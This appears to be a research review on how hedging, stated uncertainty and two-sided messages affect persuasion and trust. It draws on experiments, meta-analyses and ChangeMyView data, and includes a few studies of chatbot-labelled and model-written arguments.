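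Both explanations treat hedges as a matter of style, but some hedges make a statement more accurate. Pishwa's *Powerless language* contrasts the social psychologists' view of hedges as signs of low power with the linguists' view of them as instructions about how to take a statement. An experiment that adds hedges to a message without changing the evidence usually can't show this gain in accuracy. If the evidence fully supported the plain version, the hedges made the message less accurate, and participants may have been right to rate it lower.

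### Hedged evidence and hedged conclusions

The effect of a hedge also seems to depend on which part of an argument contains it. In Durik, Britt, Reynolds and Storey (2008), hedging statements of data made arguments less persuasive, while hedging interpretations of the data did little harm.

In the bypass argument, a writer could hedge the evidence ("a bypass worked in perhaps seven of ten comparable towns") or the conclusion ("the bypass will probably cut traffic"). The hedge on the conclusion is a qualifier in Toulmin's sense, and readers may expect one whenever a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The hedge on the evidence puts that evidence in doubt, and may also look careless, since the writer could have checked the number. Software that counts hedges would treat the two sentences alike.

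Oba and Berger point out that even this more careful design mixed different hedges. Durik and colleagues compared an unhedged version of an argument with one containing both "probably" and "possibly", although "probably" suggests a much higher chance.

### Which hedges cost least

Oba and Berger classified hedges by how likely they make the claim sound and by whether the speaker takes personal ownership of it. "I believe" suggests a higher likelihood than "I guess", and "it looks to me like" is personal, unlike "it looks like".

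In a test of likelihood, 111 people chose one of two articles to read. One would take longer for the same pay, but it came with a recommendation from an earlier participant. When the recommendation was "This will be a great article", 63% chose the longer article. The share was also 63% when the recommendation began with "I believe", but only 20% when it began with "I guess".

A similar experiment with another 111 people tested whether a hedge is more persuasive when speakers present the opinion as their own. The plain recommendation persuaded 68%, "Looks to me like this will be a great article" persuaded 63%, and "Looks like this will be a great article" persuaded 44%. The impersonal hedge persuaded significantly fewer people than the plain recommendation, but the difference between the two hedges was not significant (p = 0.10).

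Oba and Berger's samples are too small to establish their conclusion that personal hedges and hedges suggesting high likelihood do not hurt persuasion. With about 37 people per condition, a result of 63% for both "I believe" and the plain statement is compatible with the hedge truly reducing persuasion by around 20 percentage points. Oba and Berger have much stronger evidence that some hedges are more persuasive than others. In a larger experiment, 400 people imagined shopping for a product such as a blender and read one of four comments on it. Their ratings of the product and of their willingness to buy it averaged 4.86 on a seven-point scale after personal hedges ("I'd argue", "It feels to me like") and 4.38 after impersonal ones ("Arguably", "It feels like").

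The same experiment found a larger gap between the "argue" and "feel" wordings, 4.91 against 4.25. Oba and Berger attribute the gap to likelihood, but "I'd argue" also implies that the speaker has reasons, while "it feels like" implies that they may not, so likelihood may not fully explain it.

They explain both effects by saying that these hedges make the speaker seem more confident, which is the confidence heuristic applied within hedged speech. "To me" limits the claim to one person's view, but they suggest that people who attach themselves to a claim seem willing to stand by it. Participants did rate such speakers as more confident, and once the analysis took those ratings into account, the type of hedge had no further detectable effect on persuasion.

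Wording mattered more when the speaker was knowledgeable. When a trusted mechanic said that a used car was "almost certainly" in good shape, people rated it higher than when the mechanic said "it feels like" it was (4.88 versus 4.53). When the speaker knew little about cars, the two wordings did equally well. Similarly, saying "I feel like this is an excellent choice" instead of "It feels like this is an excellent choice" raised ratings by 0.84 points for an experienced restaurant server and by 0.33 for a new one.

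An honest speaker can more easily follow advice to present a view as their own than advice to express a higher likelihood. Changing "it looks like" to "it looks to me like" leaves the stated odds roughly where they were, but changing "probably" to "almost certainly" raises them to around 90% on the scale that Oba and Berger cite from work at the CIA. Someone with evidence from seven of ten towns would be overclaiming if they made the second change.

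A later version of this research, by Oba, Berger and Boghrati, uses experiments and an analysis of millions of online reviews and reaches the same conclusions about likelihood and ownership. It also reports that hedging can protect a speaker from backlash without making the message less persuasive, much as admitting doubt protected witnesses who turned out to be wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator* adds that personal hedges helped less when the speaker was a brand, because confidence mattered less in that case.

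Most messages in Oba and Berger's experiments were a single sentence of praise without reasons, so the choice between "I believe" and "I guess" may matter less in an argument that includes evidence.

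## Experiments on hedged scientific claims

Scientists usually hedge for a reason, such as a small sample or an imprecise measurement. When they speak to the public, many leave out both the hedges and the reasons for fear of seeming incompetent, and reporters often cut any that remain. Jensen (2007) called this streamlining in *Simplifying Science* and noted that nobody knew whether it changed readers' opinions of scientists and journalists.

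Researchers have since run dozens of experiments on the question, and many measure trust in the source separately from belief in the claim. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a reader may trust a scientist more for admitting that a study was small, but give the study less weight.

### Limitations in cancer news

In this field, "hedging" includes both using words such as "might" and "likely" and telling readers about a study's weaknesses. *The effects of lexical and discourse-based hedging in news stories* calls the latter discourse-based hedging.

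In a 2008 experiment, Jensen gave 601 participants news stories about cancer research. Some stories mentioned the research's limitations, attributing them either to the scientists who had done the work or to scientists who were not involved. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when a story included limitations, and more when it attributed them to the scientists who had done the work. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) reports that ratings of the scientists' expertise did not change.

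Perhaps readers took the admission as a sign of honesty because it went against the scientists' own interest. An outside critic's remark isn't evidence of the scientists' honesty, and it also suggests that experts disagree. But Jensen measured credibility, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers who trusted the scientists more also believed the findings more.

Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues followed this up in *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, using 1,082 people and four news stories. Readers of the hedged stories were less fatalistic about cancer. Gustafson and Rice list no effect on readers' scepticism or backlash against health advice.

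### Ranges and vague statements

A scientist can state uncertainty as a range or in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people. One group saw only that number. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". The topics made no meaningful difference, so the averages below combine them:

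| Average rating | Number only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the number | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly lowering trust in it or in the writers. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

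This comparison is a little unfair because the two versions give different information. From the range, readers learn that the estimate is off by about 5% at most, while "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit. Readers who don't know how wrong a number could be have some reason to trust it less.

That explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that people should also react to the amount of uncertainty. The second experiment halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed, and trust did not fall steadily as the stated uncertainty grew. People seem to have reacted more to the admission of uncertainty than to its size. "A lot higher or lower" reduced trust about as much as "somewhat higher or lower", which suggests that readers may not reward well-chosen qualifiers.

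Adding "estimated" or "around" before a number did not change readers' trust, possibly because it did not make them more aware that the number was uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr et al., 2023) cites a similar result for "may" and "possibly", which made statements seem more complex but no less credible.

Across the four online experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with a range, which was not significant, and by 0.21 with a verbal statement. Kerr and colleagues found much the same pattern among 10,519 people. Ranges slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source, while uncertainty expressed without numbers reduced both.

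The BBC experiment used a real article about unemployment in October 2019. Some readers saw that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They thought the figure slightly less certain than readers of the unhedged version did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. This was a mild test, since the range was narrow and applied to only one of the article's figures.

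An average effect can also be near zero because people react in opposite ways. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a series of studies on environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A score from one or two raters would depend heavily on which kind of reader they were.

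### Four kinds of uncertainty

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and suspected that the results conflicted because the experiments had tested different things. They sorted the messages into four kinds. The examples here apply their scheme to the bypass:

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Effects in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | "The bypass will cut traffic by 10 to 20%" | Positive or none |
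| Deficient (a gap in knowledge) | "Nobody has studied towns with two rail stations" | Mixed |
| Consensus (expert disagreement) | "Some traffic engineers expect no change" | Mostly negative or none |
| Scientific (a general caveat) | "This is the best information we have, but it may change" | Mixed, from few experiments |

Expert disagreement accounted for most of the harm. One explanation is that disagreement gives readers evidence against the claim as well as doubt about it, so it should usually change their best guess. If one engineer gives the bypass an 80% chance of working and another gives it 20%, a reader who averages the two ends up at 50%. If a single engineer says "between 70% and 90%", the reader's best guess can stay at 80%.

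People may also dislike conflict for its own sake. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, participants rated the credibility of doctors who gave information about a medicine. The average rating was 62 for doctors whose information was ambiguous and 51 for doctors whose information conflicted, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Some of that gap is reasonable, because when two doctors contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

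The mixed results for gaps in knowledge are understandable, because the label covers both trivial gaps and gaps that undermine the whole claim. A general caveat, by contrast, applies equally to every scientific finding, so it doesn't help readers judge how far to trust a particular one.

*The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans, using climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food, and machinery hazards as topics. Only disagreement did significant harm, and only when the topic was climate change.

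The favorable results for technical uncertainty are less secure. Gustafson and Rice say they found no negative effects, but their table lists an early set of experiments by Johnson and Slovic in which ranges raised trust and lowered perceived expertise. The result also depends on how a reviewer classifies the messages. Gustafson and Rice classed "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as a gap in knowledge, so they counted the harm that van der Bles and colleagues found as an effect of knowledge gaps. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) gives nearly the same sentence as an example of technical uncertainty.

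Guo and colleagues combined 71 studies with 62,895 participants, and treated gaps in knowledge and general caveats as one category. Uncertainty of this kind raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. Technical uncertainty made attitudes to the claim less favourable by 0.15 standard deviations, though only three studies measured this, and expert disagreement made them less favourable by 0.12. Neither had a significant effect on credibility. These effects are small, so the case against mentioning expert disagreement is weaker than a count of significant results suggests.

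Readers' existing beliefs also affect how they respond to uncertainty. One vaccine experiment in the 2020 review portrayed scientists as divided over safety, which made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less supportive. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, argue that stating uncertainty reduces trust in a source more when the evidence better fits what readers already believe. However, when van der Bles and colleagues gave people migration figures, those with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall but reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. The two results may be compatible, because an attitude to immigration is different from a belief about the number of immigrants.

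### When the evidence changes

Readers seldom find out whether a news story was right, but during a pandemic they often do. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). In the certain version, the vaccine was 60% effective, there was "a very good chance" that it would work for you, and restrictions would end. In the uncertain version, it was between 50% and 70% effective because the data did not allow a more precise estimate, there was "a chance" that it would work for you, and restrictions might end. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine's effectiveness was nearer to 40%.

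Before the bad news, the two groups were equally trusting of the representative and equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards trust fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that had heard the certain version, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. Willingness to have the vaccine also fell further in that group, although the final difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Admitting uncertainty limited the speaker's loss of trust, much as it had protected witnesses who made a mistake.

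However, the uncertain speaker was also less wrong, because the new figure was 20 points below the certain estimate but only 10 points below the bottom of their range. The two versions also differed in several promises besides the number, so the experiment can't show which wording protected the speaker.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, found similar protection when the claim was not a percentage. Their 800 participants read a statement from a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation, and later learned that the finding had changed. The authority lost less trust if it had communicated uncertainty at the start.

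Batteux and colleagues had expected uncertainty to do some initial harm, because an earlier vaccine experiment had found lower trust and lower willingness after wording such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". They suggest that the vagueness of that message caused the drop. But Kerr and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw a numerical range for a forecast of COVID-19 deaths also expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. A forecast of deaths is more frightening than last quarter's unemployment rate, and its range may be much wider.

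*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty of projections reduced trust in some contexts. Downplaying it could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but a later reversal in the projections could shrink that gain or even reduce trust in science. Scores collected before the reversal would not capture these later effects.

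### Trust in the scientist and belief in the finding

The most direct evidence on trust in sources is a meta-analysis of 28 studies, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). It found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the individual studies found no significant effect.

Some of those studies compared hedged texts with texts that asserted certainty (the boosted version in the bypass example), and others with texts that merely left uncertainty out (the plain version). According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), the control texts in 18 of the 28 studies also contained hedges, which would make any real effect harder to detect. The average effect was still close to zero in the seven studies without major flaws of this kind, but seven studies can't rule out a small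 effect, and nearly all of the 28 used invented messages rather than real communicators.

*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 participants on intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge may be limited or wrong. In one experiment, 317 people read about a researcher working on long COVID. Some read a colleague's remark that she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", others read that she was "not afraid to assert what she knows", and a third group read an article that described neither trait. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 6.43 for the humble researcher, 5.62 for the assertive one, and 6.17 for the neutral one. The gap between the humble and neutral researchers was not significant, so most of the difference between the humble and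 assertive researchers came from people trusting the assertive one less because she seemed arrogant.

Those descriptions came from a third party. In the fifth study, 679 people read an interview in which a scientist discussed the benefits of a break from social media. The scientist either showed personal humility, for instance by admitting that an original prediction had been wrong, or described the limits of the study's methods or results. The last column of the table is a simple average of the other two, to imitate a score that merges trust and belief:

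| Interview | Trust in the scientist | Belief in the research | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.05 | 5.39 | 5.72 |
| Personal humility | 6.17 | 5.32 | 5.75 |
| Limits of methods | 6.15 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Limits of results | 6.28 | 4.89 | 5.59 |

Trust did not differ significantly between versions, perhaps because every version scored near the top of the scale. Belief was significantly lower after either account of the study's limits, but not after an expression of personal humility.

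Readers who learn that a result may not apply to everyone should believe it less, unless they had already allowed for that. The drop in belief can therefore mean that the scientist communicated well, but a merged score penalizes it. In this example, taking the averages at face value, describing the limits of the results would score higher than the neutral interview only if trust made up more than about two thirds of the score. Personal humility carries no such penalty, although it tells readers much less about how strong the evidence is. A writer who wanted a high merged score would learn to sound modest and omit the limitations.

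Distinguishing trust from belief also helps to separate two penalties for hedging. A loss of belief is consistent with a penalty for claiming less, while a loss of trust is consistent with a penalty for admitting doubt. Scientists who give a range or explain a limitation usually lose little or no trust. A loss of belief is more common, but the experiments rarely establish how much less readers should believe the claim, because that would require a standard for what a well-informed reader should conclude.

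The bypass argument has such a standard, since the evidence supports about 70% confidence. Suppose a councillor is 70% sure the bypass will work after reading the hedged version and 95% sure after reading the boosted one. A scorer who asks only how convincing each version was will favour the boosted one. By asking separately how reliable the writer seems and how likely the bypass is to work, the scorer would find that the boosted version had left the councillor 25 points too confident.

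## Meta-analyses of messages that admit opposing arguments

A writer can also show less than full certainty by mentioning an objection. Unlike a hedge, an objection gives readers a reason to doubt the claim, and the writer can still state the claim just as firmly. In Toulmin's scheme, a hedge is a qualifier and an objection belongs to the rebuttal. *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing, risk perceptions*, a study of advertising for genetic tests, varied hedges and objections separately.

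Researchers call a message one-sided if it ignores opposing arguments and two-sided if it mentions them. A two-sided message is refutational if it also answers them. The bypass argument could take any of these forms:

- **One-sided:** "The bypass will cut traffic in the town centre. In seven of ten comparable towns, a bypass did."
- **Objection left standing:** The same text, followed by "Opponents say that new roads attract new drivers."
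- **Objection answered:** The same text and objection, followed by "But those seven towns still had less traffic after three years, when new drivers had had time to appear."

A refutational message admits an objection but doesn't sound unsure. It may even sound surer than a one-sided message, because the writer has considered the objection and dismissed it. So a preference for refutational messages wouldn't show that people like doubt.

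### The army experiment and the meta-analyses

Early in 1945, the US Army wanted soldiers to expect a long war against Japan even after Germany's defeat. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, who described the research in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), played soldiers one of two radio programmes arguing that the war would last at least two more years. One programme gave only the arguments for this view, and the other also mentioned arguments against it. On average, the two were about equally persuasive. But the two-sided programme did better with men who had expected a short war and with those who had more schooling, while the one-sided programme did better with men who already expected a long war.

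Later experiments gave conflicting results about which form was better, partly because researchers used "two-sided" both for messages that answered objections and for messages that didn't. Allen (1991) separated the two kinds in a meta-analysis and found that messages that answered objections persuaded more than one-sided ones, while messages that left objections unanswered persuaded less. Allen, Hale and colleagues had found the same order in *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), an experiment that compared all three forms using 17 messages.

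O'Keefe's meta-analysis (1999) covered 107 comparisons with 20,111 participants. O'Keefe gives the main results in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). A positive correlation means that the two-sided message was more persuasive than the one-sided one:

| Two-sided message | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Objections answered | 42 | 0.08 |
| Objections left standing | 65 | −0.05 |
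| Both kinds combined | 107 | About 0 |

The two effects almost cancel, so a reviewer who combined them would conclude that mentioning the other side makes no difference.

Both effects are small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the refutational message has about a 55% chance of being more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the one-sided message. For a message that raises objections without refuting them, the chance is about 47%.

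The results also vary widely between studies. Across all 107 comparisons, the 95% prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, is −0.28 to 0.27. Mixing the two forms can't explain most of that spread, because their averages differ by only 0.13. So although answering an objection helps on average, it may not help a particular argument.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from mentioning the objection, because a refutational message usually contains an extra argument, the answer to that objection. O'Keefe reports that messages with more completely stated supporting arguments were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.14 across 18 studies. A fair comparison would add the same extra fact to the one-sided message without the objection. In the bypass case, that means adding "and those towns still had less traffic after three years."

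### Advertising, credibility and persuasion

O'Keefe found that the penalty for unanswered objections came mainly from topics other than advertising, such as public policy. Advertisements that admitted a flaw without answering it were about as persuasive as one-sided advertisements, and people found them more credible. Eisend's meta-analysis of two-sided advertising (2006) also found a gain in credibility. Some of its effect sizes came from the same participants, however, so it contains fewer independent results than effect sizes.

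Perhaps advertisements escape the penalty because people expect them to hide every flaw, so admitting one is a surprising sign of honesty. Advertisers can also choose a harmless flaw. A company that admits its jacket comes in only two colours gives buyers little reason to doubt that it is warm. But the usual objections to a policy argument challenge its main claim. For example, a bypass won't work if new roads attract enough new drivers, and a councillor who learns this for the first time has good reason to be less sure about the bypass.

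Credibility and persuasion need separate scores, as trust and belief did in the experiments on scientists. Outside advertising, O'Keefe found no dependable gain in credibility from raising objections without answering them, so writers on those topics can't count on added trust to make up for being less persuasive.

### Why answering an objection might help

People may see a writer who mentions the other side as more honest. If so, mentioning an objection should help even when the writer doesn't answer it, and should help most when the writer had a reason to hide it. It should help less if readers think the law required the disclosure. The results for advertising fit this account, but outside advertising, messages that leave objections unanswered are less persuasive, so any gain from seeming honest is often too small to make up for the doubt the objection raises.

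Another explanation is that hearing an objection answered prepares people for later counterarguments. In a 1953 experiment by Lumsdaine and Janis, one-sided and two-sided programmes were about equally persuasive at first. Among listeners who heard arguments for the other side a week later, the one-sided programme lost nearly all its effect, while the two-sided one kept most of it.

Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. McGuire (1961) compared messages of about 600 words that either supported a belief or refuted attacks on it. In this line of research, refuting attacks generally protected beliefs better than adding support did, and the protection could extend to attacks the message had not mentioned. *Immunizing with information* explains that a weakened attack prompts people to think of further arguments and refute them. But inoculation predicts an advantage after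 a counterattack, so it can't explain why messages that refute opposing arguments are more persuasive immediately. A score given right after reading also doesn't measure protection against later attacks.

The explanation may be simpler. Some readers already have the objection in mind, and a one-sided message leaves them unanswered. Suppose 60 of 100 councillors have already thought of the new drivers, and that the objection lowers confidence in the bypass by 10 percentage points in anyone who thinks of it and gets no answer. The average loss is then:

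- one-sided message: 0.6 × 10 = 6 points
- objection left standing: 1.0 × 10 = 10 points
- objection answered: 0 points

The version that answers the opposing argument does 6 points better than the one-sided version, and the version that leaves it unanswered does 4 points worse. The meta-analyses found the same order, and the ratio is close to that of O'Keefe's two averages, although nobody in the example has formed a view of the writer's honesty. The 60% is invented, and a real answer would seldom remove all doubt, so the example shows only that the order of the results can't establish that honesty is the cause.

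An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking people beforehand which objections they know. If relevance matters, answering an objection should increase persuasion mainly among people who already knew it, and raising it without answering it should reduce persuasion most among people who didn't. If honesty matters, people who know the objection should trust a writer more for mentioning it, even if the writer doesn't answer it. To test for inoculation, the experimenter would measure attitudes again after a counterattack that includes some objections the original message didn't raise.

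### Readers with strong opinions

The army result suggests that two-sided messages suit audiences who disagree. In *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes* (2021), Xu and Petty tested messages that argued against people's existing views. The more people based those views on morality, the more a two-sided message increased their openness compared with a one-sided one. This held for an issue that divides society fairly evenly and for one on which most people agree. They found a similar pattern for strong attitudes on relatively non-moral topics in three more studies with 963 participants, reported in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (2022).

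In *People on opposite sides*, Young advises advocates to show clear respect for the reasons behind the other view while arguing for their own. Respect is a plausible explanation, but people with strong opinions may also know more objections, in which case the relevance explanation predicts the same result. People can also be open to a view without adopting it, so these studies don't show that a two-sided message would persuade most people who hold a strong moral view.

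Someone who already supports the bypass may find the objection about new drivers distracting, while a committed opponent may stop reading if the argument omits it. A panel of mostly supporters could therefore score the version most likely to persuade opponents too low.

### Messages from chatbots

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, tested refutational messages that carried an AI label. Their 543 participants in China first read a false claim that pregnant women should not have the flu vaccine. They then read a correction that either gave only the evidence for the vaccine's safety or first acknowledged common concerns and then refuted them. The label attributed the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission, or to an unspecified online source. Participants rated the statement that pregnant women can safely have the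 vaccine from 1 (totally wrong) to 7 (totally right):

| Labelled source | One-sided correction | Refutational correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| Health authority | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| Unspecified | 5.26 | 5.59 |

Overall, the refutational correction raised belief by 0.31 points, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13, which is a little above O'Keefe's average. The gain looks largest for the chatbot, but it did not differ significantly between sources (p = 0.47). The study tested only one topic and had no version that left the concerns unanswered. Because it varied the label, it shows how people respond to messages they attribute to a chatbot, which may differ from how they respond to text that chatbots write.

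Xu and colleagues found that people rated the refutational correction as more persuasive, and that the higher rating was statistically linked to their greater belief. They did not test whether the gain came from trusting the source more, which would have been hard to determine because ratings of persuasiveness and credibility correlated at 0.85. They cite an earlier experiment in which two-sided corrections worked especially well on people with stronger mistaken beliefs, partly because those people appreciated the acknowledgement.

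*I understand your perspective* (2026) compared counterarguments written by language models with human replies that had changed someone's mind online. The models used far more language associated with trust and less that conveyed knowledge, although knowledge was the category strongly associated with changes of opinion. These categories don't show whether a reply answered an objection, but a model can evidently sound sympathetic to the other side without saying much about that side's arguments.

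A more direct test could borrow the design of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In those experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after reading a model's message or talking with the model, which followed one of eight randomly assigned persuasion strategies. To repeat the meta-analyses' comparison on machine-written text, researchers could tell some models to ignore objections, others to mention them without answering them, and others to answer them.

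### Fairness or the appearance of completeness

O'Keefe finds the main result encouraging because people who argue responsibly should defend their view against objections, and those who do so tend to persuade more. But the experiments compared whether a message answered objections, not whether it chose the strongest ones or described them fairly. A writer can answer objections by refuting a weak one or by calling a strong one exaggerated.

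Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested the effect of misrepresenting an opponent's argument. In three experiments with 200 participants each, people read exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker restated the first speaker's argument accurately, distorted it, or didn't restate it. In all three conditions, the second speaker then gave the same argument for the other charity. Compared with no restatement, distortion lowered the speaker's trustworthiness by about 0.35 points and the reasonableness of the reply by about 0.7 on seven-point scales, but did not significantly affect persuasion. Accurate restatement did not score significantly higher than no restatement on any of the three measures.

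The distortion would therefore have lowered a score for reasonableness but not one for persuasion. These participants also had the advantage of having just read the argument that the speaker distorted, whereas someone who scores a single essay sees only the writer's version of the other side. Younis also describes an earlier experiment by Bizer and colleagues in which distorting an opponent's position helped a political candidate when participants thought the election was in a distant state, but not when they thought it was in their own. Scorers with little stake in a topic may be similarly easy to mislead.

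A judge, human or machine, who gives credit whenever a writer raises and answers an objection rewards the appearance of completeness. To reward fairness, the judge has to know the strongest objections and check whether the answers work. O'Keefe notes that people who examine a message closely become more sensitive to the quality of its arguments, so closer reading should help, but a reader still can't notice that the writer left out an important objection if the reader has never heard of it.

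Rewarding refutation also creates a problem when an objection is sound. A writer arguing for the bypass can't refute the fact that bypasses failed in three of the ten comparable towns. An honest writer would mention those towns and conclude that the bypass will "probably" work, while a less honest one might call them special cases without evidence. A judge who looks only for a rebuttal would prefer the less honest argument. A better judge would give full credit to a writer who either answered the objection or lowered the certainty of the conclusion to match it.

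## Hedges and changed minds in online debate records

Most of the experiments on hedges and objections used messages that researchers wrote. Online debates contain arguments that people wrote to persuade someone, and enough of them to reveal small differences. But nobody assigned the hedges at random. People who hedge may also write longer or kinder replies, and either habit could explain a difference in how often they persuade people.

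### How ChangeMyView records a changed mind

People who post a view on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView have to explain it in at least 500 characters, accept that they may be wrong, and talk to the people who challenge them. If a reply changes their view, they award it a delta and explain why. Each delta therefore scores a particular reply, as judged by the person it was meant to persuade.

Deltas are a crude score, though. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that a delta is one person's yes-or-no signal and almost certainly understates smaller shifts. A poster whose confidence falls from 95% to 75% may award nothing. If hedged arguments tend to produce small shifts, deltas will undercount their successes. Deltas are also rare. Ta, Boyd and colleagues, in *An Inclusive, Real-World Investigation of Persuasion in Language and Verbal Behavior*, collected direct replies to posts from 2013 to 2018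 and found that 99.39% of the replies had not earned a delta.

### Winning and losing replies to the same post

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) compared replies that had earned a delta with replies to the same post that hadn't. They paired each winner with the loser whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with the winner's, which gave them 3,456 pairs for the main analysis. Both writers in a pair had faced the same poster and had probably made similar points, so differences in wording should be easier to see.

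The winners used more hedges, both in their opening replies and across everything they wrote to the poster. Tan and colleagues suggest that a hedge may make an argument easier to accept by softening its tone. But the winners also wrote more, and length alone predicted the winning opening reply in about 60% of pairs. Longer replies contain more words of nearly every kind, and the winners used both more positive words and more negative words than the losers.

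There weren't enough replies to match pairs on both vocabulary and length, so Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one and compared them again. The difference in hedges was no longer significant, although winners still included significantly more links. They warn that cutting can remove a large part of a reply, so a difference that loses significance may still be real. If writers tend to hedge in their closing lines, for instance, the cut would remove those hedges from the longer reply.

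They also measured hedges as a share of all words, but this share is not on their list of significant differences. The test was strict because it corrected for the large number of features they tried, so it could have missed a small difference. Still, a higher count can easily go with a lower share. If a losing reply has 5 hedges in 200 words and a winning reply has 6 in 300, the winner has more hedges but only 2 per 100 words, compared with 2.5 for the loser.

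### When the count and the rate disagree

Quensel and colleagues analysed 11,567 ChangeMyView comments from Tan's collection, so their forum result draws on the same debates as Tan's and is not independent confirmation. They compared this result with the speech-writer ratings of about 5,300 short arguments from Toledo's group at IBM.

In the IBM data, each extra hedge was associated with a rating 0.011 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. With about 16 raters per argument, one fewer vote corresponds to nearly six extra hedges. On ChangeMyView, each extra hedge was associated with 3% higher odds of winning a delta. About half the comments in this collection won a delta, so one more hedge corresponds to a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to 50.7%. On the forum as a whole, where about 0.61% of direct replies win, it would correspond to a rise to about 0.63%.

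Hedge counts explained about 0.3% of the variation in the IBM ratings. The corresponding figure for deltas was about 1%, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the second comes from a model of yes-or-no outcomes.

An appendix gives results for other ways of measuring hedges. In the table below, an asterisk marks a statistically significant result, and tokens are words and punctuation marks:

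| Measure of hedging | Change in IBM rating | Odds of a delta multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One more hedge in the whole text | −0.011* | 1.030* |
| One more hedge in the first sentence | −0.029* | 1.018 |
| One more hedge in the last sentence | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| One more hedge per 100 tokens | −0.003* | 0.98* |

Quensel and colleagues conclude that hedging helps on ChangeMyView and hurts in the IBM data, but the last row shows that ChangeMyView replies with a higher rate of hedging were slightly less likely to win. The appendix gives an odds ratio of 0.124 for a full unit, which would mean going from a text with no hedges to one made entirely of hedges. One more hedge per 100 tokens is a hundredth of that unit, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.124^0.01, or about 0.98, and so to about 2% lower odds of winning.

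The rate also has only about one thirtieth of the count's explanatory power for deltas, which suggests that the count was mostly a proxy for length. Quensel and colleagues did not include length among the 16 features they tested, and the number of hedges in the whole text was the only feature that grows directly with it. In the IBM data, by contrast, the rate predicted ratings slightly better than the count did. Those texts were limited to 36 words, so differences in length could distort the count less.

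The 0.98 for ChangeMyView may reflect the length of replies rather than any harm from hedging. If most people write one "I think" regardless of length, short replies will have the highest hedging rates, and short replies tend to lose anyway. A rate can therefore mislead in the opposite direction from a count. A better analysis would enter hedging and word count as separate predictors.

Ta and colleagues analyzed 9,020 direct replies, half of which had earned a delta. They measured 15 features, including the percentage of words that were hedges and the percentage that expressed certainty. To predict which replies had earned a delta, they used LASSO regression, which drops any feature that adds too little to the prediction. It kept word count, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, analytical language and references to oneself, but dropped both hedges and words of certainty.

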